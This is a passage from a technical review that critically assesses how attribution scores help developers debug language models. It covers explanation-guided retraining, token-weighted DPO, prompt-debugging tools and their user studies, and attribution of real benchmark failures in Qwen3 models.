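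In their accuracy tests, Lee and colleagues simulated user feedback on a sentiment classifier with existing human annotations of the words that justified each label. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), a team that overlaps with Lee's, ran nearly the same experiment more thoroughly in *ER-Test*. Both teams trained BigBird, a BERT-style model for long texts, on sentences from film reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the same form of penalty throughout.

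| Training | Film sentences | Amazon reviews | Yelp reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMD, no feedback | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
| XMD, marks on each sentence | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |
| ER-Test, no feedback | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| ER-Test, marks on each sentence | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| ER-Test, general lists of sentiment words | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |

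The gains appear almost entirely on unfamiliar kinds of review, as one would expect if the penalty removes shortcuts. But the 12-point gain on long film reviews in *XMD* is probably inflated, because its starting point of 82.0% looks low by chance. The *ER-Test* figures average three training runs, and without feedback those runs had a standard deviation of 6.8 points on these reviews. Even the 5.7-point gain in *ER-Test* is smaller than that.

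For hate speech, the simulated feedback marked names of groups, such as "muslims", as words the model should ignore. The effect depended on which training texts the penalty covered. On one unfamiliar dataset, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 62.3% when the penalty covered texts the model had classified correctly, but rose to 67.9% when it covered texts the model had misclassified. A developer would need separate test data to know which version to keep.

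### Where the gains come from

A repaired model can improve because a person added knowledge, because the penalty regularised the model generally (discouraged it from fitting its training data too closely), or because the person learned something about the model from the scores. Only the last would be a benefit of showing attribution scores.

*ER-Test* gives the clearest evidence that the gains come from human knowledge. Its annotators marked words that supported the correct label and never saw the model's scores. The general lists of sentiment words, which weren't written for this model, worked about as well. The penalty used gradient times input, an attribution method that had done badly at finding planted words in BERT. Replacing it with attention weights gave similar or slightly better results on the unfamiliar reviews. Accurate attributions therefore don't seem necessary for these gains.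 However, a learned attribution method often did worse, which Joshi and colleagues suspect is because they had not trained it to be faithful.

Regularisation may also contribute. Ross and colleagues note that penalising the gradients of all inputs, with no human marks, can improve performance on new data. This could help explain some results in *ER-Test*. Marking 5% of the training sentences tended to work better than marking 50%. In another comparison, 30 minutes of marking words, enough for about 16 sentences, helped on average as much as 24 hours of labelling new sentences. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the new labels did poorly at first because they came from different annotators. But 16 marked sentences can't contain much information about the model's shortcuts. Applying the same penalty to randomly chosen words would show how much the choice of words matters.

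Scores did have some measurable uses. In *ER-Test*, researchers used them to choose which sentences people should mark. With 5% of the sentences marked, accuracy on long film reviews was 96.5% when they chose the sentences whose top scores were lowest, compared with 92.4% when they chose at random. The advantage disappeared on artificial tests of specific language skills. Lee and colleagues also timed two graduate students, who needed about 60 seconds per text to correct the model's highlights and 110 seconds to mark words from scratch. This is a direct comparison with a no-explanation control, but it covers only two people and doesn't measure the quality of the marks. People who start from existing highlights may accept too many of them.

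The experiments with LIME and FIND had no such control. A fair version would add one, along with a placebo group, and give all participants the same time and the same way of changing the model. For FIND, the placebo could be shuffled word clouds, since people can't judge a hidden feature without some description of it.

Penalising attribution scores during training also makes them less useful for checking the repair. Training has pushed the scores towards the desired pattern, so sensible highlights afterwards are not independent evidence that the repair worked. Wang and colleagues had already shown, by manipulating BERT models, that gradients can change while predictions stay the same. The developer has to test the repaired model on inputs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

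### Token weights in preference training

The network in *FIND* had about 27,000 trainable weights, whereas current language models have billions and write answers instead of choosing a class. Developers who use a model through a hosted service often can't retrain it and have to change the prompt instead. For those who can retrain, researchers have recently used attribution scores in preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected.

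A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer $y^+$ relative to the rejected answer $y^-$, compared with a fixed earlier copy of the model. It treats every token alike. A weighted version minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t w_t^+\,r_t^+-\sum_t w_t^-\,r_t^-\Big]\Big),\qquad r_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

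where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed copy and $\beta$ is a constant. Ordinary DPO sets every weight $w_t$ to 1. If only one phrase in a rejected answer is dangerous, good weights would concentrate the correction on that phrase.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, compute the weights by mixing gradient-based scores with a bell curve that favours the middle of the answer. They also add a second loss term that pulls the model's own answers towards preferred ones. On three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the method averaged 62.3 across six benchmarks, compared with 57.7 for ordinary DPO and 62.1 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

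They also tested random weights as a control, which helps separate the benefit of the scores from the benefit of reweighting in general. The table shows two of the six categories they report for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

| Token weights | Instruction following | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.5 | 76.8 |
| Random | 55.0 | 78.0 |
| All equal | 58.0 | 80.0 |
| Gradient scores only | 60.0 | 82.5 |
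| Gradient scores and bell curve | 63.5 | 86.8 |

Gradient scores beat random and equal weights, which suggests they contain information useful for training. But the differences are small and come from one small model, with no indication of how much results vary between runs. Adding the bell curve, which depends only on a token's position, helped more than replacing equal weights with gradient scores, but the comparison doesn't include the bell curve alone.

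It is also unclear why these scores should identify the words that people liked or disliked. They measure each token's influence on the model's top-scoring next token at the end of the answer, not on anyone's preference. In Yang and colleagues' example about a headache, "medical attention" and "painkillers" receive high weights, which is plausible but doesn't show that the weights are faithful.

People still choose the answer they prefer in this kind of training, but nobody reviews the token weights. Yang and colleagues suggest that the weights could reveal the source of a bias, but do not test whether anyone can use them that way. Other methods also set the weights automatically. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention, and *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) matches the two answers to calculate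 them, without using input attribution. *GAW-PO* (2026) reduces the penalty on tokens in the rejected answer when penalising them seems likely to interfere with good behaviour.

These methods are meant to improve training in general. To fix a particular fault, a developer would still have to notice it and collect pairs of answers that illustrate it. An experiment could let developers correct the token weights for those pairs before training, and compare the result with using automatic weights and with spending the same time writing more pairs.

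## Prompt-debugging tools and what developers say of them

Developers who can't retrain a language model fix its faults by rewriting the prompt. Attribution scores may highlight a sentence in their own instructions, which they can rewrite in seconds. The review classifier that relied on "3 out of 10" couldn't be fixed this way, because the highlighted words were the reviewer's and the fault lay in the model's weights. However, a prompt is usually a template that software fills with new text on every run, so an edit that corrects one output may spoil others.

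### What developers want to know

In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied how people change such templates. They interviewed 16 developers, including eight graduate students and seven software engineers, and watched eight master's and doctoral students edit prompts in their own projects for up to an hour each. From the interviews and observations, they listed 50 questions that developers ask while changing a prompt. In a survey, 50 developers, including the eight they had watched, rated how often the questions came up and how much a tool that answered them would help. In a revision covering tools up to October 2026, the researchers also checked which of the questions 72 research and commercial tools address.

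| Question | Comes up always or often | A tool would be very or extremely helpful | Tools that address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the prompt might have caused this behaviour? | 88% | 85% | 2 |
| Which part of a change made two versions behave differently? | 83% | 86% | 0 |
| Which code does this part of the prompt depend on? | 91% | 83% | 0 |
| Which part of the examples, context or other input might have caused this behaviour? | 58% | 75% | 0 |

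The percentages are high partly because respondents rated a question only if they had already called the wider task frequent or helpful. Ratings of the wider tasks are lower. Of the respondents, 68% said tool support would be very or extremely helpful for debugging by reading the prompt, 62% said so for debugging by comparing two versions, and 48% for understanding code dependencies.

None of the 50 questions is about how much a particular word or token influenced the output. Two in the table come close, because they are about which part of a prompt or its context caused a behaviour, and attribution scores are one way to find that part. But developers may not ask for something they have never seen. The interviewers also asked them to imagine a system that had perfectly recorded every prompt and output, which naturally leads to requests for history and search. The study is therefore good evidence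 that developers want help finding causes, but weak evidence about whether they would want scores to do it.

Some causes of misbehaviour lie outside the prompt. One student's video game agent misbehaved because the surrounding code gave it information about hidden levels. Attribution scores might have highlighted that information, but they couldn't have shown which code put it there. Another student spent over 55 minutes reading the code that assembled a coding agent's prompt.

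### A faulty example about onion soup

*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built at Google for finding the part of a prompt that influenced an answer. The developer clicks on part of the model's answer and sees a heatmap of attribution scores over all the text before it. The scores come from the gradient norm or gradient times input, which are fast enough for interactive use. Sequence Salience can group the scores by word, sentence, line or paragraph. When the developer edits the prompt, the tool reruns the model and updates the heatmap.

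The main case study is a prompt that recommends dishes to restaurant customers. It contains three worked examples, each with the customer's likes and dislikes, a dish, an analysis and a recommendation. In one example, the customer dislikes onions and the dish is onion soup. The analysis correctly mentions the onions, but the recommendation is "You have to try it." The developer tests the prompt with quiche Lorraine and a customer who likes cheese but can't eat eggs. The output from Gemma, Google's open model, mentions that the quiche contains eggs but still recommends trying it.

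The developer clicks on this recommendation and groups the scores by sentence. Among the worked examples, the analysis of the onion soup has the highest score. That sentence is correct, but the developer reads the next one and notices that the two contradict each other. The developer corrects the recommendation in the example and runs the prompt again, and Gemma then gives the right advice.

The scores narrowed the search to one example, the developer found the mistake by reading it, and the new run tested the fix. However, the developer is imaginary and the faulty prompt comes with the tool. The prompt is also short enough that many people would find the mistake just by reading it. The Learning Interpretability Tool's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a tutorial on the same cases, asks readers how long they took to spot the mistake without help, but it gives no times for people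 using the heatmap.

The tutorial does describe how the heatmap and the output changed after three different edits.

| Edit | Heatmap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the onion soup recommendation | Largely the same | Changed from wrong to right |
| Move two added principles from before the examples to after them | Changed dramatically | Similar recommendation |
| Remove calculator notes from a maths problem | Focused more on the relevant numbers | Still wrong |

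In the maths problem, the model had to subtract 105 from 1,000 and answered 995. The developer guessed that the notes were distracting it and removed them. The heatmap then looked as one would hope, but the model still got the answer wrong.

These cases don't show that the scores are unfaithful. Gemma may rely on the analysis of the onion soup just as much when the recommendation after it is correct. A heatmap shows which passages influenced an answer, and a passage can have the same influence whether its content is right or wrong. A high score is therefore a reason to read a passage, but doesn't mean it contains an error. Developers still have to check the output to see whether a repair worked. Tenney and colleagues describe the scores as useful heuristics and acknowledge that most of these methods don't causally predict a model's behaviour. They report no user study.

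### Scoring a sentence instead of a token

Sequence Salience scores tokens first and then adds up the scores in each group $G$:

$$\Phi_G=\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i.$$

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), most of them at Huawei, do the same in *PromptExp*. The version of their tool that did best in their tests masks one token at a time, generates a new answer and measures how far its meaning has moved from that of the original. If $e(y)$ is a vector that represents the meaning of answer $y$, the token's score is

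$$\phi_i=1-\cos\big(e(y),\,e(y_{\setminus i})\big).$$

This version needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any hosted model.

Adding up token scores can mislead in two ways. When scores are never negative, as with the gradient norm, longer sentences tend to get higher totals. Thirty tokens that score 0.1 each add up to 3, while five tokens that score 0.4 each add up to only 2. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments can look too important, though they saw no major problem in informal use. The total can also be too low when any one of several words is enough to trigger the behaviour. For the moderation model that flags either "kill" or "shoot", a sentence containing both would score 0 because each word does, although deleting the sentence would stop the message from being flagged.

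Other tools avoid the second problem by choosing the groups first and then removing whole groups. In FeatureSHAP, Vitale and colleagues use GPT-4.1 mini to divide written prompts into groups and a parser to divide code into statements. They base the Shapley values on how similar the new outputs are to the original. Grouping also makes the calculation practical. If 200 tokens form 8 groups, the number of possible subsets falls from $2^{200}$ to 256.

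*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, a tool that parses each sentence and removes only grammatically optional phrases. About 97% of the resulting variants contained no new grammatical errors, which reduces the risk that the model is reacting to broken text. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose the groups of words themselves.

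How a user groups the text affects how much they can learn. In an example from Boyle and colleagues, GPT-4o mini correctly advised a customer who won't eat raw meat not to choose a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. Scores for whole sentences highlighted the two relevant ones, but didn't show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. When the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", those phrases scored highly, and CafGa's fidelity measure rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This measure is a deletion test that also runs in reverse, and it gives users some protection against regrouping the text until the heatmap merely looks sensible. But Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the check is partly circular, because both the scores and the measure depend on removing text.

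For debugging, the choice of output measure may matter more than the choice of groups. PromptExp and FeatureSHAP measure how much the output changes, not whether it improves. Removing the task description usually changes the output most, so the description tends to score highest even if the fault lies elsewhere. In one FeatureSHAP example, the two parts that described a function's core behaviour received over 78% of the total score. CafGa and LLM Analyzer instead let the user define a test, such as whether the answer contains "no", and estimate how often the model's answers pass it. A developer can use such a test to investigate which part of the prompt makes a particular fault more likely.

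### Ratings from developers and students

Dong and colleagues tested PromptExp with ten developers from industry, most of whom had more than three years' experience. Each had 20 minutes for three tasks based on Llama 2's outputs, and nobody worked without scores. The developers first rated the explanations of five prompts for being reasonable and accurate, with an average of 4.2 out of 5. This rating mostly measures plausibility, since they couldn't see what the model had used. They then rated how well the scores explained four wrong sentiment labels, with an average of 3.8. In one case, Llama 2 had labelled "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it" as positive, and PromptExp highlighted "fun movie". Seven of the ten found this explanation useful, but a person could easily have guessed it from the sentence.

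In the last task, the developers used the scores to shorten two programming prompts. They rated the tool's help at 4.2, but Dong and colleagues don't report whether the shortened prompts still worked. One original prompt asked for a Python function that checks whether all the characters in a string are unique, and banned augmented assignment, a shorthand such as `x += 1`. A participant removed the low-scoring words, including the task description and the ban, and kept the function's name and return type. The model could probably infer the task from the function's name, but not the ban.

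A low score is a poor reason to delete a requirement. Vitale and colleagues point out that a requirement can score close to zero either because the model ignored it or because the model would have met it anyway. In the first case, the developer should make the requirement more prominent.

Vitale and colleagues surveyed 37 people from their academic network about FeatureSHAP, including software engineers, doctoral students and early-career faculty. Each person looked at six highlighted examples of GPT-4.1 nano writing or summarising code. Participants rated whether the brightest parts were the most important, and whether the highlights helped them understand the output and would help them accept, modify or reject it. The researchers report that participants found the scores meaningful and helpful for making decisions.

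No participants rated the same outputs without highlights, and none made a decision that the researchers could mark as right or wrong. The researchers also chose the examples by length, regardless of whether the model's output was correct. The study therefore doesn't show whether the highlights would help people reject bad code or persuade them to accept it, as the coloured tags in the HoT experiment led people to accept wrong answers.

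### Preferences, exploration and a quiz

Boyle and colleagues came closer to testing debugging. Ten people used CafGa to create explanations for five kinds of task. Six had experience with machine learning, but none had used attribution before. One kind of task, inspired by the onion soup case, used prompts with errors in their worked examples. The researchers report only ratings, not how many participants found the errors. On a scale of 1 to 7, the four novices rated the tool's ease of use at 3.0 and its help in understanding the model at 6.3. The other six gave 5.0 and 5.8. The groups are tiny, and the novices' high rating for understanding may not mean the tool helped them, since ratings were a poor guide to benefit in the simulation experiments.

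Four other people who worked with AI then compared these human-made explanations with those from two automatic methods, MExGen and PartitionSHAP. They chose the human-made explanation as most helpful 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. But on the faulty prompts, PartitionSHAP tied with the human-made explanations at 50% each. People probably divide text in ways that other people find natural, so the overall result is better evidence that the human-made explanations were readable than that they helped anyone find a fault.

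Cheng and colleagues gave eight people, recruited through a university mailing list, 20 minutes to explore one answer from GPT-3.5 with LLM Analyzer. Seven of them already knew about explanation methods. All eight completed the task, but Cheng and colleagues don't report whether their conclusions were correct. Participants rated the tool 4.6 out of 5 for helping with what-if questions and 3.8 for explaining why the model gave its answer. Two had trouble interpreting the Shapley scores.

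All eight began with the scores, and nearly all then looked for small edits that changed the answer. One found that removing two seemingly irrelevant phrases made the model answer wrongly. This suggests using the scores to find a place to start and edited inputs to gather evidence. Similarly, one of the six researchers whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed separately said that attributions alone were not enough for making decisions and that concrete examples helped.

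Replacing text can also reveal faults that removing it would miss. In a demonstration, GPT-3.5 correctly recommended the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a woman who was 22 weeks pregnant. Cheng and colleagues then changed this to 38 weeks, when they consider the drug unsuitable. The model recommended it less often, but still did in some cases. A score for the phrase "at 22 weeks gestation" couldn't have exposed that problem, because it only measures how the output changes when the phrase is removed. The use case was hypothetical, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge they haven't evaluated the tool on a practical application such as debugging.

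Only the study of ELIA, a web application that shows several analyses of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, included a scored test. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, had 18 computer science undergraduates use an attribution heatmap and two displays of the model's internal activity, each with a description written by a second AI model. The students answered three multiple-choice questions per display, and average scores ranged from 95% for novices to 100% for experts.

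Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced barriers to understanding, but every student had both the displays and the descriptions, so the results can't show whether either helped. The questions may simply have been easy. Eidt and Feldhus tested whether students understood the displays, not whether they could fix anything. Students gave the heatmap a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study. The written descriptions also need checking, because about one in nine of their claims about the attribution results (23 of 204) failed an automated check. That check compared the text with the scores, not with the model's behaviour.

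The table separates what people said about the tools from measures of debugging success, such as faults fixed, time taken or the quality of the edited prompt.

| Tool | Participants and task | Comparison | Ratings and preferences | Measured success at debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence Salience | No user study | None | None | None |
| PromptExp | 10 developers rated explanations and shortened two prompts | None | 3.8 to 4.2 out of 5 | None reported |
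| LLM Analyzer | 8 people, most familiar with explanation methods, explored one answer | None | 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness | None reported |
| CafGa | 10 people created explanations and 4 others compared them | Two automatic methods | Human-made explanations preferred 64% of the time | None reported |
| FeatureSHAP | 37 practitioners and researchers rated six examples | None | Favourable | None |
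| ELIA | 18 undergraduates used three displays | The other displays | Median of 3 out of 5 for the heatmap's ease of use | None; 95–100% on a comprehension quiz |

None of these studies randomly assigned developers to fix prompts with or without scores.

### What the tool builders get right

Even without such a study, the builders' case for scoring larger units is convincing, because developers rarely fix a prompt by changing half a word. They replace an example, rewrite an instruction or remove a document, so a score for each of those units corresponds to an edit they could make. User feedback supports this. PromptExp's word-level explanation of a 33-word prompt received only 3.5 out of 5, and one participant said that long prompts made the results hard to interpret.

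They also argue that developers can test a hint at once, which limits the harm from a misleading score. If the heatmap points to the wrong example, the developer edits that example, sees that the output is still wrong and has lost perhaps a minute. Someone who uses highlights to decide whether to trust an answer gets no such correction.

But quick reruns also help developers who don't have scores, so the benefit of the scores is the number of failed edits they prevent. That number is probably small for a 15-line prompt, and none of the user studies tested the very long prompts where it could be larger. The best evidence that scores add something to quick reruns is still Arora and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews. A similar experiment with prompts could use CafGa's faulty examples, give every participant an editor and a way to rerun the model, and test the edited prompts on new inputs.

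Attribution could also help developers find which part of a prompt edit changed the model's behaviour, which none of the 72 tools in Liang and colleagues' study does. The old prompt would be the baseline input, and the scores would go to the developer's individual edits instead of to words. Five edits can be combined in 32 ways, so testing every combination on 20 inputs would take 640 runs. Most combinations would also be prompts that a person might have written, unlike text with words masked out. LLM Analyzer's replacements come close to this, but none of the tools described here scores the edits between two versions of a prompt.

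Suppose a prompt passes 90% of its tests. Edit A alone leaves the pass rate at 90%, edit B alone lowers it to 85%, and both together lower it to 60%. The Shapley values are −12.5 points for A and −17.5 for B, which add up to the total loss of 30 points. A developer who saw only these scores might undo B and keep A. That would restore the pass rate to 90%, but undoing A and keeping B would also bring it back to 85%. Most of the damage comes from combining the edits, which the developer could see from the four pass rates but not from the Shapley values. One of PromptExp's participants similarly asked to see the model's answers to the altered prompts as well as the scores calculated from them.

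## Attribution applied to real failures of current models

Most tests of attribution scores as a debugging aid use faults that researchers planted. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to explain 926 wrong answers that language models gave on standard benchmarks. The models generate text as current chatbots do, but they are small. About two-thirds of the wrong answers came from Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the rest from a 4-billion-parameter model in the same family.

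### Reducing a wrong answer to two tokens

An answer may contain hundreds of tokens, so Tan and colleagues begin by looking for the first one where it goes wrong. Four large language models each propose a candidate, and people check the cases where at least two models propose the same token. The researchers then look for a replacement. They take the highest-ranked suitable token from the original model's ten most likely ones or, failing that, from the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model. If neither list has one, they choose a token by hand. They accept the replacement only if it leads to a correct answer.

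The number to explain is the difference between the two logits:

$$\Delta\ell=\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\ell_{\text{right}}=\mathbf h\cdot(\mathbf u_{\text{wrong}}-\mathbf u_{\text{right}}).$$

Here $\mathbf h$ is the last layer's activation at the final position, and $\mathbf u_v$ is the vector that turns it into a logit for token $v$. The researchers keep only cases where $\Delta\ell$ is above 1, which means the model gave the wrong token more than $e\approx2.7$ times the probability of the right one.

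AttnLRP then passes this difference back through the network to the input. Tokens with positive scores pushed the model towards the wrong choice, and those with negative scores pushed it towards the right one. Tokens that the model has already written in its answer can also receive scores, so a reader still has to avoid the self-attribution fallacy. Tan and colleagues grey out special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, because these often receive very large scores.

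### A comma in a Shakespearean itinerary

IFEval, a benchmark of explicit instructions, includes a prompt to write an itinerary for a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, without using any commas. Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The alternative token, "and", would have continued the line without breaking the rule.

If the instruction had worked, the word "commas" in the prompt should have a clearly negative score, because it should make the model less likely to write a comma. The score is clearly negative in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B. Tan and colleagues conclude that the smaller model gave a relevant token too little weight.

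The paper uses this case again to compare attribution methods. Plain gradients gave their strongest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP emphasised "not allowed" and "commas". This seems to contradict the first description, but both could be right if "commas" had a large score with the wrong sign, meaning that mentioning commas made the model more likely to write one. Consistent with this, the instruction's tokens had an average score that was not negative in Qwen3-0.6B across the IFEval failures. A developer could test this explanation by rewording the rule to avoid the word "commas", for instance as "use full stops as your only punctuation".

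That would be a useful hint, but developers learn almost nothing from the diagnosis that the model gave the instruction too little weight. The prompt forbids commas and the model wrote one, so the output already shows that the instruction had too little effect.

Tan and colleagues also attribute some failures to the model putting too much weight on irrelevant tokens. In one task from EvalPlus, a Python programming benchmark, the program must return the even digits between two numbers that can come in either order. The loop should therefore start from the smaller number, with `range(min`. Qwen3-0.6B wrote `range(a`, which fails when the first number is larger, and an earlier "(a" had a high score in the heatmap.

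Almost any failure will fit one or both of these diagnoses. The sum of the AttnLRP scores roughly follows $\Delta\ell$, which is positive in every case, so the tokens that favoured the error must have outweighed those that opposed it. A reader can always describe this as too much weight on the tokens that favoured the error or too little on those that opposed it. Too little weight on relevant tokens was the most common diagnosis on all four benchmarks.

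### Following influence through the layers

When a heatmap doesn't seem to explain a failure, Tan and colleagues build an attribution graph. Each node is a token's hidden state at one layer, and each connection shows how much relevance passes between two states. Unlike graphs built from learned features, this one doesn't require training extra networks for each model. A simple implementation would need a separate backward pass for every state, so they process several states at once. For a 754-token input to Qwen3-0.6B, processing 16 at a time cut computation time from 2.63 seconds to 0.63.

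In the main example, the prompt requests two names for a tonic, each in double angle brackets. The next sentence, which begins with "First", instructs the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of the brackets that should have started its answer. The logit for "First" was 5.25 higher than the logit for the brackets, which made "First" about 190 times as likely.

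The graph shows the opening brackets in the prompt gaining influence at layer 16, where they briefly had more than the word "First". "First" then made large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 and ended up with more influence than the brackets. This might interest someone who can edit the network's activity, but a person who writes prompts can't change what happens at layer 18. They could put quotation marks around the text to be repeated, but the heatmap already supports that edit, since it gave "First" a large positive score. Tan and colleagues still count this case as one that the heatmap did not explain.

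### How many failures the scores explained

Most failures never reached the attribution stage. The table shows how many gave a usable pair of tokens, with counts calculated from the reported percentages. The last column, taken from the appendices, shows how many cases scores or graphs explained in samples that two people labelled.

| Benchmark | Average input length | Failures | Usable pairs | Explained by scores or graphs |
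|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 54 tokens | 265 | 55 (20.8%) | 18 of 21 |
| GAIA2 (tasks for AI agents) | 12,374 tokens | 300 | 51 (17.0%) | No count reported |
| MATH (mathematics) | 116 tokens | 91 | 37 (40.7%) | 5 of 16 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 169 tokens | 270 | 53 (19.6%) | 12 of 19, then 24 of 34 |

Overall, 196 of the 926 failures (21%) gave a usable pair. Most of the others were excluded because no single alternative token would have corrected the answer, which ruled out 67% of the IFEval failures and 68% of the GAIA2 ones. In EvalPlus, the researchers also couldn't identify the first wrong token in 43% of cases. The remaining failures are therefore those that changing one token would have fixed, and these are probably easier to explain than the rest.

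Tan and colleagues show the full breakdown only in a bar chart, but it can be estimated from the appendices. They analyse 57 cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus. They describe these as all the usable cases, although their percentages imply there were 145. Input scores explained 34 of the 57 (60%). In the first round of labelling, scores or graphs explained 35 of 56 cases. If this count is comparable with the 34 of 57, the graphs added very little, but the labels may have changed between the two counts.

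Applying each benchmark's rate to its usable pairs gives about 95 explained failures out of 626 on these three benchmarks, or 15%. Input scores alone explained about 14%. For GAIA2, the researchers say only that input scores were enough in most usable cases. Even if input scores had explained every usable pair on all four benchmarks, that would be 21% of the failures. Tan and colleagues say on the project's web page that the method reveals meaningful patterns "in the majority of cases", which is true of the usable pairs but not of all failures.

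Mathematics was the hardest area for attribution. In one problem, Qwen3-0.6B had to continue $(1.0175)^{20}\approx1.4$ and chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. No word in the prompt caused this mistake, so attribution had nothing useful to highlight. In another problem, most of the influence came from the start-of-text marker, which has no content, and very little came from the reasoning.

The people who judged whether a heatmap explained a failure also often disagreed. In the first round, two annotators chose the same category, out of three, for 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%. Tan and colleagues were judging their own method and knew the right token in every case. A developer reading a heatmap alone is more like an annotator in the first round.

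### Masking the highest-scoring tokens

Tan and colleagues ran one test that doesn't depend on how someone interprets a heatmap. For 60 failures, they masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's top prediction.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Failures where the first choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP (another set of LRP rules) | 2.0 | 100% |
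| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

AttnLRP needed fewer than half as many tokens as gradients, which suggests that its ranking contains useful information. But the researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen tokens. In a prompt of about 50 tokens, masking any two content words might often change the next token. The test also counts a failure as fixed if a different wrong token becomes the most likely prediction.

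*ICE* (2026) shows why it matters to compare attribution scores with random ones. It tested two attribution methods on seven language models, and in a third of the configurations the attribution scores did worse than random ones. The results also varied by up to 44 percentage points depending on how the test removed tokens.

Tan and colleagues suggest, based on their masking results, that developers use heatmaps to find the parts of a prompt to rewrite. They didn't rewrite any prompts to test this, and no developers took part. The suggestion also doesn't suit their most common diagnosis, that the model gave an instruction too little weight. In that case the developer needs to strengthen the instruction, whereas masking removes words that pushed the model towards the error. Some of the highest-scoring tokens may also be in the model's own partial answer, which a developer can't rewrite.

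The method also requires the developer to know in advance the correct answer, the exact token where the model went wrong and an alternative token that would have corrected it. On three benchmarks, at least two of the four large models picked exactly the same token as the point of error in only 56 to 74% of cases, though this rose to 87 to 89% when the researchers allowed a gap of up to three tokens. The choice of alternative matters less. When the researchers tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same.

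Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot handle errors that build up over several steps. CAGE, from Walker and Ewetz, addresses a related problem, but nobody seems to have applied the two methods together to real failures.

Other researchers can try the method with Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*, an open-source toolkit with a web interface. Microsoft has not released the prompts or outputs from the study, so outsiders can't check which heatmaps the researchers counted as explanations.

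### Larger models and later checkpoints

Many of these failures may not matter to developers who use stronger models. Tan and colleagues ran the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on the smaller model's IFEval failures, and both preferred the right token in most cases. The average scores also became more negative, including those for the instruction. The researchers take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons rather than by exploiting misleading cues.

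Most of this shift follows from the arithmetic. If a larger model gives the right token a higher probability than the wrong one, $\Delta\ell$ is negative, and scores that explain $\Delta\ell$ will tend to be negative too. How the scores divide between parts of the prompt is more informative, because it shows that the instruction itself began to count against the error, which a negative $\Delta\ell$ does not guarantee.

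The same applies to their study of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from different stages of training. The scores changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of fine-tuning, when the logit difference also fell sharply. Most of this early change was in the scores for the task description and the partial answer, while the instruction's scores fell more steadily. A developer who only wants to know whether training has fixed a failure can check the logit difference or run the prompt again.

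### Removing passages that the model did not use

Some systems act on attribution scores automatically, so no one has to interpret heatmaps. Researchers can measure success by whether the answers improve.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use scores to remove irrelevant passages from a prompt. Simple averages of attention weights are unreliable because a model has many attention heads, separate units that each distribute attention in their own way. Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head. The score for passage $s$ is

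$$\phi_s=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(s),$$

where $a_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to the passage while the model writes its answer. Training chooses the weights $\theta_{lh}$ so that the scores predict the effects of ablation. It takes about 64,000 runs of the model (32 ablations for each of 2,000 examples). After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

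Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested pruning on 4,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on two passages and the rest are distractors. The model answered once, AT2 scored the passages, and the model answered again with only the highest-scoring ones. Answers were better than with the full set of passages, and they improved more than when passages were scored by average attention or by a LIME-like method that ran 32 ablations per question. The size of the gains appears only in a graph.

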